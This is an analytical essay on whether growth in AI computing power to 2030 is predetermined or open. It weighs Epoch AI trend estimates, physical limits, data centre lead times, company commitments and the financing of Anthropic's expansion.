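Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. With fewer bits, a chip can complete more operations a second. This gain is already part of performance per chip, so it is not a separate fourth factor. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement to this change. If that took ten years, as the twelvefold gain in hardware efficiency on the same page did, it averaged about 1.23 times a year. The page also attributes only a fourfold increase to longer runs, whereas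 1.53 times a year would give about 70-fold over a decade. The two calculations evidently cover different models or years, so a planner shouldn't mix figures from both.

A FLOP total counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so low precision complicates what the total means. Lowering precision also adds to compute growth, but 4-bit training would leave little room to go lower. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) suggests that 8-bit training could be standard by about 2028 and that 4-bit training may follow, if developers can keep it stable. Training runs can get only so much longer, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. Growth in the number of chips, the largest contributor, depends most directly on money.

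### How the chosen period changes the trend

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. In October 2026, it reported a growth factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Neither figure is a mistake. The first is higher because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Nvidia had begun selling the H100 in volume.

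Over five years, the difference becomes large:

3.3⁵ ≈ 390

2.5⁵ ≈ 98

A planner who used the January figure would expect four times as much new compute in the final year as one who used the October figure. The later rate falls outside the January estimate's 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year because the interval measures how well a constant rate fits past data and does not allow for the rate to change.

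For a projection to 2030, the period since 2024 is probably the better guide, because the industry cannot repeat its first rush to buy chips. But that period provides less than three years of data, and one change of chip generation is still under way. Growth rates measured over longer periods are even lower. Epoch AI once estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019.

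Similarly, the figure of 4 to 5 times a year for training compute comes from a 2024 analysis in which Epoch AI tried several periods and groups of models. Training compute for the ten largest models at any time had grown 5.3 times a year since 2010, but only 4.2 times a year since 2018. Including two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that used unusually large amounts of compute for its time, lowered the rate since 2018 to 3.3 by raising the starting point. Compute for the largest language models had grown about 5 times a year since mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

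Epoch AI also checked the range against later models. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. This match somewhat overstates the range's predictive accuracy, because Epoch AI chose the range with GPT-4 already in the data. Using only models from before GPT-3, it would have needed a range of 3 to 7 times a year.

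For data centres, the choice of period can raise or lower the measured growth rate. Epoch AI starts its trend in August 2024, when the investment boom began to produce finished buildings, and finds growth of 3.3 times a year. Pilz and colleagues start in 2019 and find 2.5 times a year for a closely related quantity. A measurement covering only late 2026 to the summer of 2027 would show almost no growth if the forecast pause occurs.

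### Four claims about 2030

"Compute will keep growing until 2030" could mean any of the following, in order of how much has to happen for them to come true:

1. The compute stock in 2030 is larger than today's.
2. It is at least ten times larger.
3. It keeps growing at the recent rate.
4. The largest training run keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year.

Chipmakers had sold a total of 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew by a factor of 2.6 during 2026, it would reach about 52 million, including about 32 million sold that year.

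If sales stopped growing and stayed at 32 million a year, four more years would add 128 million chips, making the stock 3.5 times today's. Even if owners scrapped every chip they now have, the stock would be 2.5 times today's. For it to be smaller in 2030 than it is now, owners would have to scrap all their present chips, and sales would have to fall by about 60% and stay at that level.

A tenfold increase needs sales to grow by nearly 60% a year, but better chips would provide much of that growth. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, buyers would need to spend only about 30% more on chips in 2030 than in 2026. If it improved by 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, they would need to spend a little over twice as much. At these rates, the stock would grow six to eight times even with no increase in spending.

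If the stock kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it would be about 46 times larger by the end of 2030. Annual sales would have to rise just as much. Buyers would have to spend about nine times as much as in 2026 even if chips improved by 49% a year, and about sixteen times as much at the slower rate of improvement. The claim about training runs implies growth by a factor of 256 to 625 over the same four years.

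A planner can therefore treat one of these claims as predetermined and another as a critical uncertainty without contradiction. The first claim is true both in a scenario where spending on chips levels off and the stock grows sixfold, and in one where the stock grows 46-fold, although the industry would be very different in each.

The claim about training runs and the claim about the stock's growth rate could each be true without the other. If chip sales slowed, a developer could keep its largest run growing for a while by using a bigger share of the world's chips. If sales kept up their pace, developers could still use the new chips to serve customers and run experiments, and the largest run would stop growing while the stock kept growing.

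## The case that growth to 2030 is settled

A planner who wants compute growth in every scenario can argue for it from four premises:

1. Training compute has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010.
2. No physical limit will stop it before 2030.
3. The money is available, and the expected returns justify spending it.
4. Companies have already ordered much of the new capacity or started building it.

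Epoch AI has supplied most of the evidence for this argument, although its own conclusion is only that growth will probably continue.

### The trend since 2010

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that forecasters should expect recent growth to continue unless they find a good reason for it to stop. A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately by extending the training compute trend.

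But a long trend does not cause future growth, as the oil industry found in 1973, and this one has become less regular. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had discovered that they could improve models greatly by teaching them to reason through problems in post-training, the stage after the main phase of training. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. If bigger runs stop producing better models, developers have little reason to pay for them.

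Epoch AI replies that developers could scale up post-training with little extra compute only because it started small. Tripling post-training raises the total training budget by 10% when it makes up 5% of that budget, but doubles the total when it makes up half. Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point within about a year and then return to enlarging the whole training run. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders know too little about recent closed models to check the prediction properly.

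The available estimates suggest that growth resumed. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest model of early 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 times Grok 4. A calculation published with *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, shows how such a number is derived. A developer with 300 megawatts of chips can perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an estimate of what a developer could have done with its chips, and nobody outside the company has measured how much compute it used.

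Another problem with extending the trend is that some of the growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake them. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, the headline growth rate of 5 times a year falls to about 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4). Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gets a similar figure, 3.5, by multiplying growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in computing power per dollar (1.35 times). So the historical record supports growth of about 3.5 times a year towards 2030, unless developers start adding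 chips faster than before.

### Whether anything physical stands in the way

The claim that no physical limit will stop growth before 2030 goes back to a feasibility study that Epoch AI published in 2024. Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year to the end of the decade, given four possible constraints: electrical power, chip production, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a training run).

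Epoch AI projected the 2030 supply of power, chips and data from utilities' forecasts, chipmakers' plans and its own research. It estimated how much of that supply one developer could put into a single run, assumed that the run would last two to nine months, and converted the result into FLOP. Almost every number in the calculation is uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range. It also linked some of the ranges. For example, when chip production grows quickly in the model, power supply tends to grow quickly too, because investors who buy chips also need electricity to run them.

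| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

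Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected power to become scarce first, then chips.

The power estimate starts with American data centre capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would use 60 of that, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 6, after allowing for more efficient chips, lower precision and longer training. The central estimate leaves a margin of only 2 gigawatts, which small changes to the growth rates could remove.

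Chip supply looks like less of an obstacle now than it did in 2024. The bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected the number of chips made to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each new chip to be about 44% faster, so that computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The actual figure since 2024 has been 2.5. Epoch AI also estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million. Even if sales stay at their likely 2026 level of 32 million a year, the total sold will pass 100 million during 2028.

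Data is the most uncertain of the four. Its highest estimate is more than 3,000 times its lowest. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, and training a model on all of it would use at most 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than the target. Going further would require images and video, or synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models to train other models.

Latency limits the size of a training run because developers train a model on one batch of data after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer before the next can start. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size the run cannot finish in time however many chips the developer buys. Epoch AI put that limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the target.

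When the study appeared, the largest known runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used ten times as much in mid-2025. The growth still needed from there is:

yearly growth factor = (2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 5 × 10²⁶)^(1 ÷ years) = 400^(1 ÷ years)

To reach the target by the start of 2030, four and a half years after Grok 4, the largest run would have to grow 3.8 times a year. To reach it by the middle of 2030, it would have to grow 3.3 times a year, and by the end of 2030, 3.0 times. Starting instead from Nesov's estimate for early 2026, it would have to grow 3.5 to 3.8 times a year to reach the target by the start of 2030, or 2.7 to 2.9 times by the end. All of these rates are slower than the 5 times a year that Epoch AI measures. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.5 times a year. At that rate the largest run would reach the target in the first half of 2030, which leaves a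 little slack.

The sites companies are building look large enough for the next few years. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If Meta used all 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for its Hyperion campus for one training run from the start of January 2028 to the start of October, at 40% of peak speed, it could train a model with about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The path to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires only 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ by then.

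The electricity grid is one possible reason to doubt the premise. The feasibility study itself reports that transmission lines take about ten years to complete, new power plants in the United States wait about five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Nesov also expects compute to reach the target late. In that forecast, the largest run reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 but doesn't reach 2.2 × 10²⁹ until 2031, so growth slows from 3.9 times a year up to 2028 to 2.2 times a year afterwards. In the same forecast, training data starts to run short in 2027, and the 2031 model would ideally train on about 15 times as much data as its developer can find.

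In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of its 2025 report, Epoch AI judged that power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that companies could probably solve the problem after that. Companies can generate their own electricity from gas, or from solar panels and batteries, and they can spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI also argued that reasoning models had made synthetic text more useful as training data.

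These replies rule out a physical stop before 2030, though perhaps not a slowdown. Even in Nesov's forecast, the largest training run grows about 170-fold between 2026 and 2031.

### Feasible, likely and predetermined

The 2024 study showed that the world could supply a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if somebody decided to pay for it, but it did not examine whether anyone would.

*AI in 2030* goes further and predicts that someone will pay for the growth. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, on clusters that cost around $200 billion and draw roughly 10 gigawatts. This prediction has less support than the physical estimates. The executive summary states that growth will "likely continue to 2030", but the supporting paragraph argues only that continued growth is feasible. Moving from feasible to likely requires the assumption that investment keeps growing, which Epoch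 AI calls the largest uncertainty for training compute.

The report also lists the reasons Epoch AI considers most credible for a departure from the trend. Society could change how it handles AI, for instance if investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly. Chips or energy could run short. Companies could also change how they produce AI, for instance if AI systems take over much of the research, which could speed growth up. Elsewhere the report mentions war, a general economic downturn, and a world where progress stalls and companies retreat to selling cheap access to their existing models.

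One of Epoch AI's own figures also casts doubt on the faster end of its forecast. In 2025, the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while under way, and that capacity was growing 2.3 times a year. If runs grew 4 times a year without getting longer, a single run would occupy about 40% of the world's capacity by 2030. At 5 times a year, it would need more than the world's entire capacity. Capacity has grown a little faster since, but five more years of growth at the top rate would still be very hard to fit within it.

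The report's summary considers six objections to continued growth: bigger models will stop improving, data will run out, power will run out, investors will give up, better algorithms will replace compute, and developers will move their chips from training to inference. Epoch AI finds none of them convincing. That is a reasonable judgement about each one, but the trend continues only if none of the six stops it. If each had a 10% chance of doing so and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all six would be about 53%. The chance is somewhat higher because the risks overlap. Disappointing models, for example, would also frighten investors. Growth at the recent rate may still be the most likely outcome.

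Growth is predetermined only if people have already made the decisions behind it, or if those decisions no longer matter. The metro line is nearly predetermined once the tunnels are half dug and the contractor has been paid. Whether AI compute has reached that stage depends on how much money has been committed and what orders have been placed.

### Who pays for it

The economic case rests on how much AI might earn. According to the 2024 study, the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so investors could justify spending trillions to capture even a small part of that. *AI in 2030* estimated that doubling output on half of all remote-work tasks could raise GDP by 7% to 10%. It also noted that the leading developers' revenues had been doubling or tripling each year, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, in line with the cost of the clusters.

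Revenue has since exceeded that. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. These figures weaken the sceptical argument from 2025 that customers would never pay enough.

The more serious doubt is how much further spending can rise. Epoch AI pointed out in the same article that capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and was taking up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. It saw no guarantee that spending would keep growing fast after 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that by October the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Companies in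 this position rely more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds. Stanciuc also cites a warning from Gartner, a research firm, that much of the money may never earn a return.

The leading developers face a related limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as everyone else, so they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's compute did too. With chips improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible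 only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Defenders of the premise can answer that investors often pay years before the returns arrive. Oracle was the first of the big companies to go cash-negative, and it expects to be cash-positive again in 2028. Defenders could also argue that the compute stock can grow without rising budgets, because level spending on better chips would still multiply it several times by 2030. This second argument is enough to support the claim that compute will rise, but not the claim that the largest training run will keep growing fourfold each year. That would require budgets to rise steeply, or one developer to take an ever larger share of the chips.

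### What companies have ordered and started to build

Only the last premise could turn a likely development into a predetermined one. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Of this, $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not started and $1.9 trillion was for other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta had committed over $800 billion. A similar count in July, which left out Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

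Some leases in the total run for 30 years, so much of the money falls after 2030. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese article on the same total, notes that the figure includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. The total excludes debts and leases already in force, and Microsoft's figures date from the end of June.

Capital expenditure is a better guide to what companies are building now. Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that, as of the end of July, the largest technology companies expected to spend $745 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion a year covers the whole AI industry.

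Press coverage tends to mix finished sites, building sites, contracts and plans, but they differ in how easily someone can stop them:

| Stage | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Breakdown or early retirement of chips |
| Under construction | Meta's Hyperion, due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028 | Delays to buildings, power or chips |
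| Under contract | The $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started | Cancellation, renegotiation or non-renewal |
| Announced | OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025 | A change of plan |

Only the first two rows list physical things. A contract is stronger evidence than an announcement because breaking it costs money, but it can commit a company to less than it appears to. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of the fine print in company filings. Meta's lease on Hyperion lasts four years from 2029, with options to extend it to 20. The initial commitment is about $12.3 billion, and Meta has promised to compensate bondholders if it leaves before 20 years. Epoch AI expects most of the site to be running before the lease begins, so lease dates are a poor guide to when chips go into use. Alphabet had $811 billion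 of purchase commitments at the end of June, and its filings do not make clear exactly what it is buying.

A contract may also add nothing to the world's compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That was a large increase in Anthropic's compute, but the chips already existed. Rising prices can also reduce how much compute a contract buys. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of that year.

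The Colossus deal also supports the case that growth is settled. When xAI no longer needed all of its capacity, another developer took it over and the chips stayed in use. Cancelled contracts are therefore a serious risk for someone planning around one company's compute, but a smaller one for someone planning around the world's compute stock, as long as enough other companies want the chips.

Existing commitments can keep spending level for longer than they can keep it growing. At the 2026 rate of $745 billion a year, the $1.9 trillion of orders other than leases would last about two and a half years, until the middle of 2029. If the big cloud companies kept raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, as they have been, the orders would run out by the spring of 2028. These estimates are rough, because the two totals don't cover exactly the same companies and some of the orders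 are for other things. Construction times suggest a similar date. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so sites that companies had started by the end of 2026 should be finished by early 2029.

### The four claims at three dates

A planner can test the four claims about 2030 for cause, mechanism, timing and whether anyone could stop the growth. The results differ by date because there are many commitments for 2027, fewer for 2028 and very few for 2030. "Today" here means the end of 2026, when chipmakers will have sold about 52 million H100-equivalents if the recent trend holds.

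| Claim | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute stock is larger than today's | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It is at least ten times larger | Out of reach (2.6 times at the recent rate) | Out of reach (6.8 times) | Fails on cause |
| It keeps growing 2.6 times a year | Narrowly fails, because of delays | Fails on cause | Fails on cause |
| The largest training run keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year | Fails, because developers can choose otherwise | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |

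The prediction of a larger stock passes at every date because most of the chips it depends on are already installed or on order. If sales stayed at 32 million a year in 2027 and 2028 and then dropped to zero, and owners scrapped every chip they have today, there would still be 64 million chips in 2030. The main threat is an event that stops production almost at once, such as a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. A planner who takes that possibility seriously should treat it as a separate shock, because it would change far more than compute.

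A tenfold increase by 2030 is quite likely, since it may need only slightly higher spending than in 2026. But it is not predetermined, because companies have not yet committed most of the money they would have to spend in 2029 and 2030.

Growth at the recent rate is closest to settled for 2027, because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started the buildings. But the rate is very sensitive to timing. If the whole industry ran three months late, the stock of compute would grow 2.0 times during 2027 instead of 2.6, even if nobody cancelled anything. Long lead times make such delays easy to cause and slow to fix. From 2028, growth at this rate would also require spending beyond what companies have already ordered.

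The claim about training runs fails even for 2027, when the chips will almost certainly exist. A developer can use them to serve customers or run experiments instead, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Nesov's forecast implies that growth of nearly 4 times a year is a fair expectation until 2028, but that growth depends on what a handful of companies choose to do.

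More modest growth qualifies as predetermined for 2027 and 2028. If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level and chips kept improving by 30% to 49% a year, the stock of AI compute would be 1.8 to 1.9 times today's at the end of 2027 and about three times today's at the end of 2028. Existing orders appear to cover that much, with some room for delays. The same assumption gives six to eight times today's stock by 2030, but that depends on purchases that companies can still decide not to make.

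## The case that the rate of growth is open

Companies have ordered enough chips and buildings to keep the compute stock rising for about two more years, but not enough to keep it growing 2.6-fold a year until 2030. Even without a crash, a war or a ban, growth could slow because bigger projects take longer to finish, training runs reach their longest useful length, or the leading developers run out of other people's chips to take over. Investors could also decide to spend less, and in November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that they would.

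### Bigger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho (2025), of Epoch AI, predicted that compute growth would soon slow because lead times lengthen as projects get bigger. They estimate the lead time for different levels of spending on compute:

| Developer's investment | What holds the project up | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
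| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 |

A developer that needs a thousand chips can reserve them from a cloud company within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and in one case Meta waited six months for an extra 10,000. Hundreds of thousands usually need a new building. Beyond that, chip factories have to expand. New manufacturing equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the chipmaker then has to install it and learn to use it without too many defects. The lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale.

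Long lead times slow growth mainly if investors order hardware in stages. Edelman and Ho argue that investors will do so, because the sums are too large and the returns too uncertain to order everything at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. Longer lead times delay that evidence and therefore the next decision.

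OpenAI is their example. In mid-2025 it probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, the time it would need to reach a trillion dollars is:

years = log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3

That puts a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030. Edelman and Ho account for lengthening lead times and move the date to around 2035, which lowers average growth in dollars from a factor of 2.2 a year to about 1.5. If chips deliver 30% to 49% more computing power per dollar each year, total computing power would then grow by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 a year instead of 2.9 to 3.3.

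The five-year delay depends heavily on investors waiting for each stage to finish. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so the last project's lead time is less than two years longer than the first's. The delay reaches five years because the waits add up. If a developer orders its next data centre while the current one is still under construction, the waits overlap, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in about 2032 or 2033.

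Edelman and Ho raise several doubts about their own forecast of a slowdown. They put the extra lead time for each tenfold increase at a year in one place and eight months in another, and they consider four months plausible. Investors might not have to wait for sales if they could use better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn. Developers can also build faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Robots and AI systems might eventually speed up construction too. Edelman and Ho still expected a slowdown, but were less confident about its size. Their forecast covers only a developer's total compute, because a developer could keep its training runs growing fivefold for another year or two by giving them more of its chips.

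Budget growth has not slowed so far. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2-fold increase in the example. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI later estimated that it would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. However, the record for the largest data centre is expected to stand from mid-2026 to the second half of 2027, which is consistent with longer building times. The mechanism is plausible, but predicting a slowdown "soon" was premature for the leading developers, and the estimate of the delay is too imprecise to base a scenario on the year 2035.

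### Longer runs stop paying

The length of training runs is limited because a developer aiming at a particular release date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. This limit would cut the growth of the largest runs to about 3.6 times a year from around 2027.

Suppose that algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length *L* gets *L* years of work out of the chips, but it has to start *L* years before the release, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). The product, L × e^(−gL), is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so:

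longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This matches Epoch AI's central estimate. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is poorly known. The interval for when developers reach this limit begins in August 2025, so some may have reached it already.

By the same formula, faster research shortens the longest worthwhile training run. If AI systems did enough of the research to improve algorithms tenfold a year, that run would last 4.6 months and, on the same chips, use a little over half as much compute. A scenario with very rapid AI research could therefore have slower growth in training compute for a while.

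If training runs stop getting longer, developers can make up for the lost growth by building faster or by linking several sites for one run. Epoch AI thinks that, with some engineering effort, they can also add new chips to a run that has already started. To match the growth rate since 2018 without longer runs, the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 1.69. Those extra chips would have to be bought, whereas a longer run uses chips the developer already has.

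### Training can't outgrow the stock for ever

If training compute grows faster than a developer's stock, training takes a rising share of the chips until there are none left to take. Suppose a developer starts with 10% of its compute in training, increases training 5 times a year, and adds to its stock 2.2 times a year:

years until training takes everything = log(1 ÷ 0.10) ÷ log(5 ÷ 2.2) ≈ 2.8

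In practice the squeeze would come sooner, because a developer that uses every chip for training has none for its customers.

But this example mixes two units. The 2.2 is Edelman and Ho's figure for growth in dollars, while the 5 is growth in operations, and a dollar buys more operations every year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, training would take about ten years to use up the stock, well past 2030. Longer runs would delay this further because they add operations without requiring more chips. As long as runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, fivefold growth in training requires only 3.6 times as many operations per second, so training's share of a stock that quadruples would fall slightly.

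So the squeeze depends on how fast the developer's own compute stock grows. If it grew only as fast as the world's, at 2.6 times a year, and training runs stopped getting longer, training would go from using 10% of the developer's stock to 100% in about three and a half years. Leading developers have avoided this by taking a growing share of the world's compute, starting from a small one.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, even though its compute had grown from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in two years. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the share to between 20% and 30%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but perhaps half of that goes to their leading AI laboratories. Together, the five companies' laboratories probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran systems that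 choose advertisements and social media posts, models from smaller developers, and models for images, video and biology. These estimates are rougher than most of Epoch AI's, especially for Google and Meta.

Epoch AI's illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic reach about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years, assumes that the world's stock triples every year. If the stock instead grew at the more recent rate of 2.6 times a year, they would reach that share in 3.2 years. Counting from the end of 2025, that moves the date from late 2030 to early 2029, which is within the period that most current scenarios cover. Other customers will compete to keep their share of the chips, so the two companies' compute growth would probably slow before then.

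### The money has to be raised again each year

Growth also depends on investors' willingness to keep paying. Capital expenditure at Alphabet and Meta already exceeds their operating cash flow, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), even the richest companies now borrow to pay for construction. Axios also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment in the United States would reach about $600 billion in 2026, or roughly 2% of GDP and a tenth of all business fixed investment. If that investment kept pace with the big cloud companies' capital expenditure, which has been growing by 70% a year, it would equal about 17% of today's GDP by 2030.

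The technology news site The Information has reported that capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Meeting that demand would cost close to $7 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion for the near term, after tracing how Anthropic paid for its expansion. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

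Most of the money pays for chips. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up for this transaction. The company buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, covers most of the possible loss on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no protection and is repaid last, so its lenders get 8.5%. A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic rents them through a company called Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

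These deals show that lenders will accept a young company's promise to pay. Some lenders did so without a guarantee from an older company, but only 13% of the debt for the chips was unguaranteed. A collapse in demand for AI could also reduce Broadcom's chip sales just when it had to pay out on its guarantee.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion scheduled for release by the summer of 2027. This resembles the staged investment that Edelman and Ho described, except that each payment depends on the delivery of equipment rather than on what the models earn. Once lenders have signed, the growth that a project pays for is therefore fairly secure through its delivery, but the next project still needs a new decision. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2028.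 At the prices in Anthropic's deals, about $45 billion a gigawatt for chips and buildings together, that would cost roughly $900 billion, or 18 times as much as the debt Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI expects lenders to become more comfortable as payments arrive and developers' revenues grow. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and Anthropic's was well above that by May. Epoch AI published the study in August, before third-quarter figures were available.

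### Permits and share prices in November 2026

Voters were unhappy about data centres before the American midterm elections on 3 November. Two days before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) examined how much new capacity politicians could still affect in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, published by SemiAnalysis. They considered 2027 "largely locked in" because about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 states with the most new capacity was already under construction. They expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, but construction had not started on most of it.

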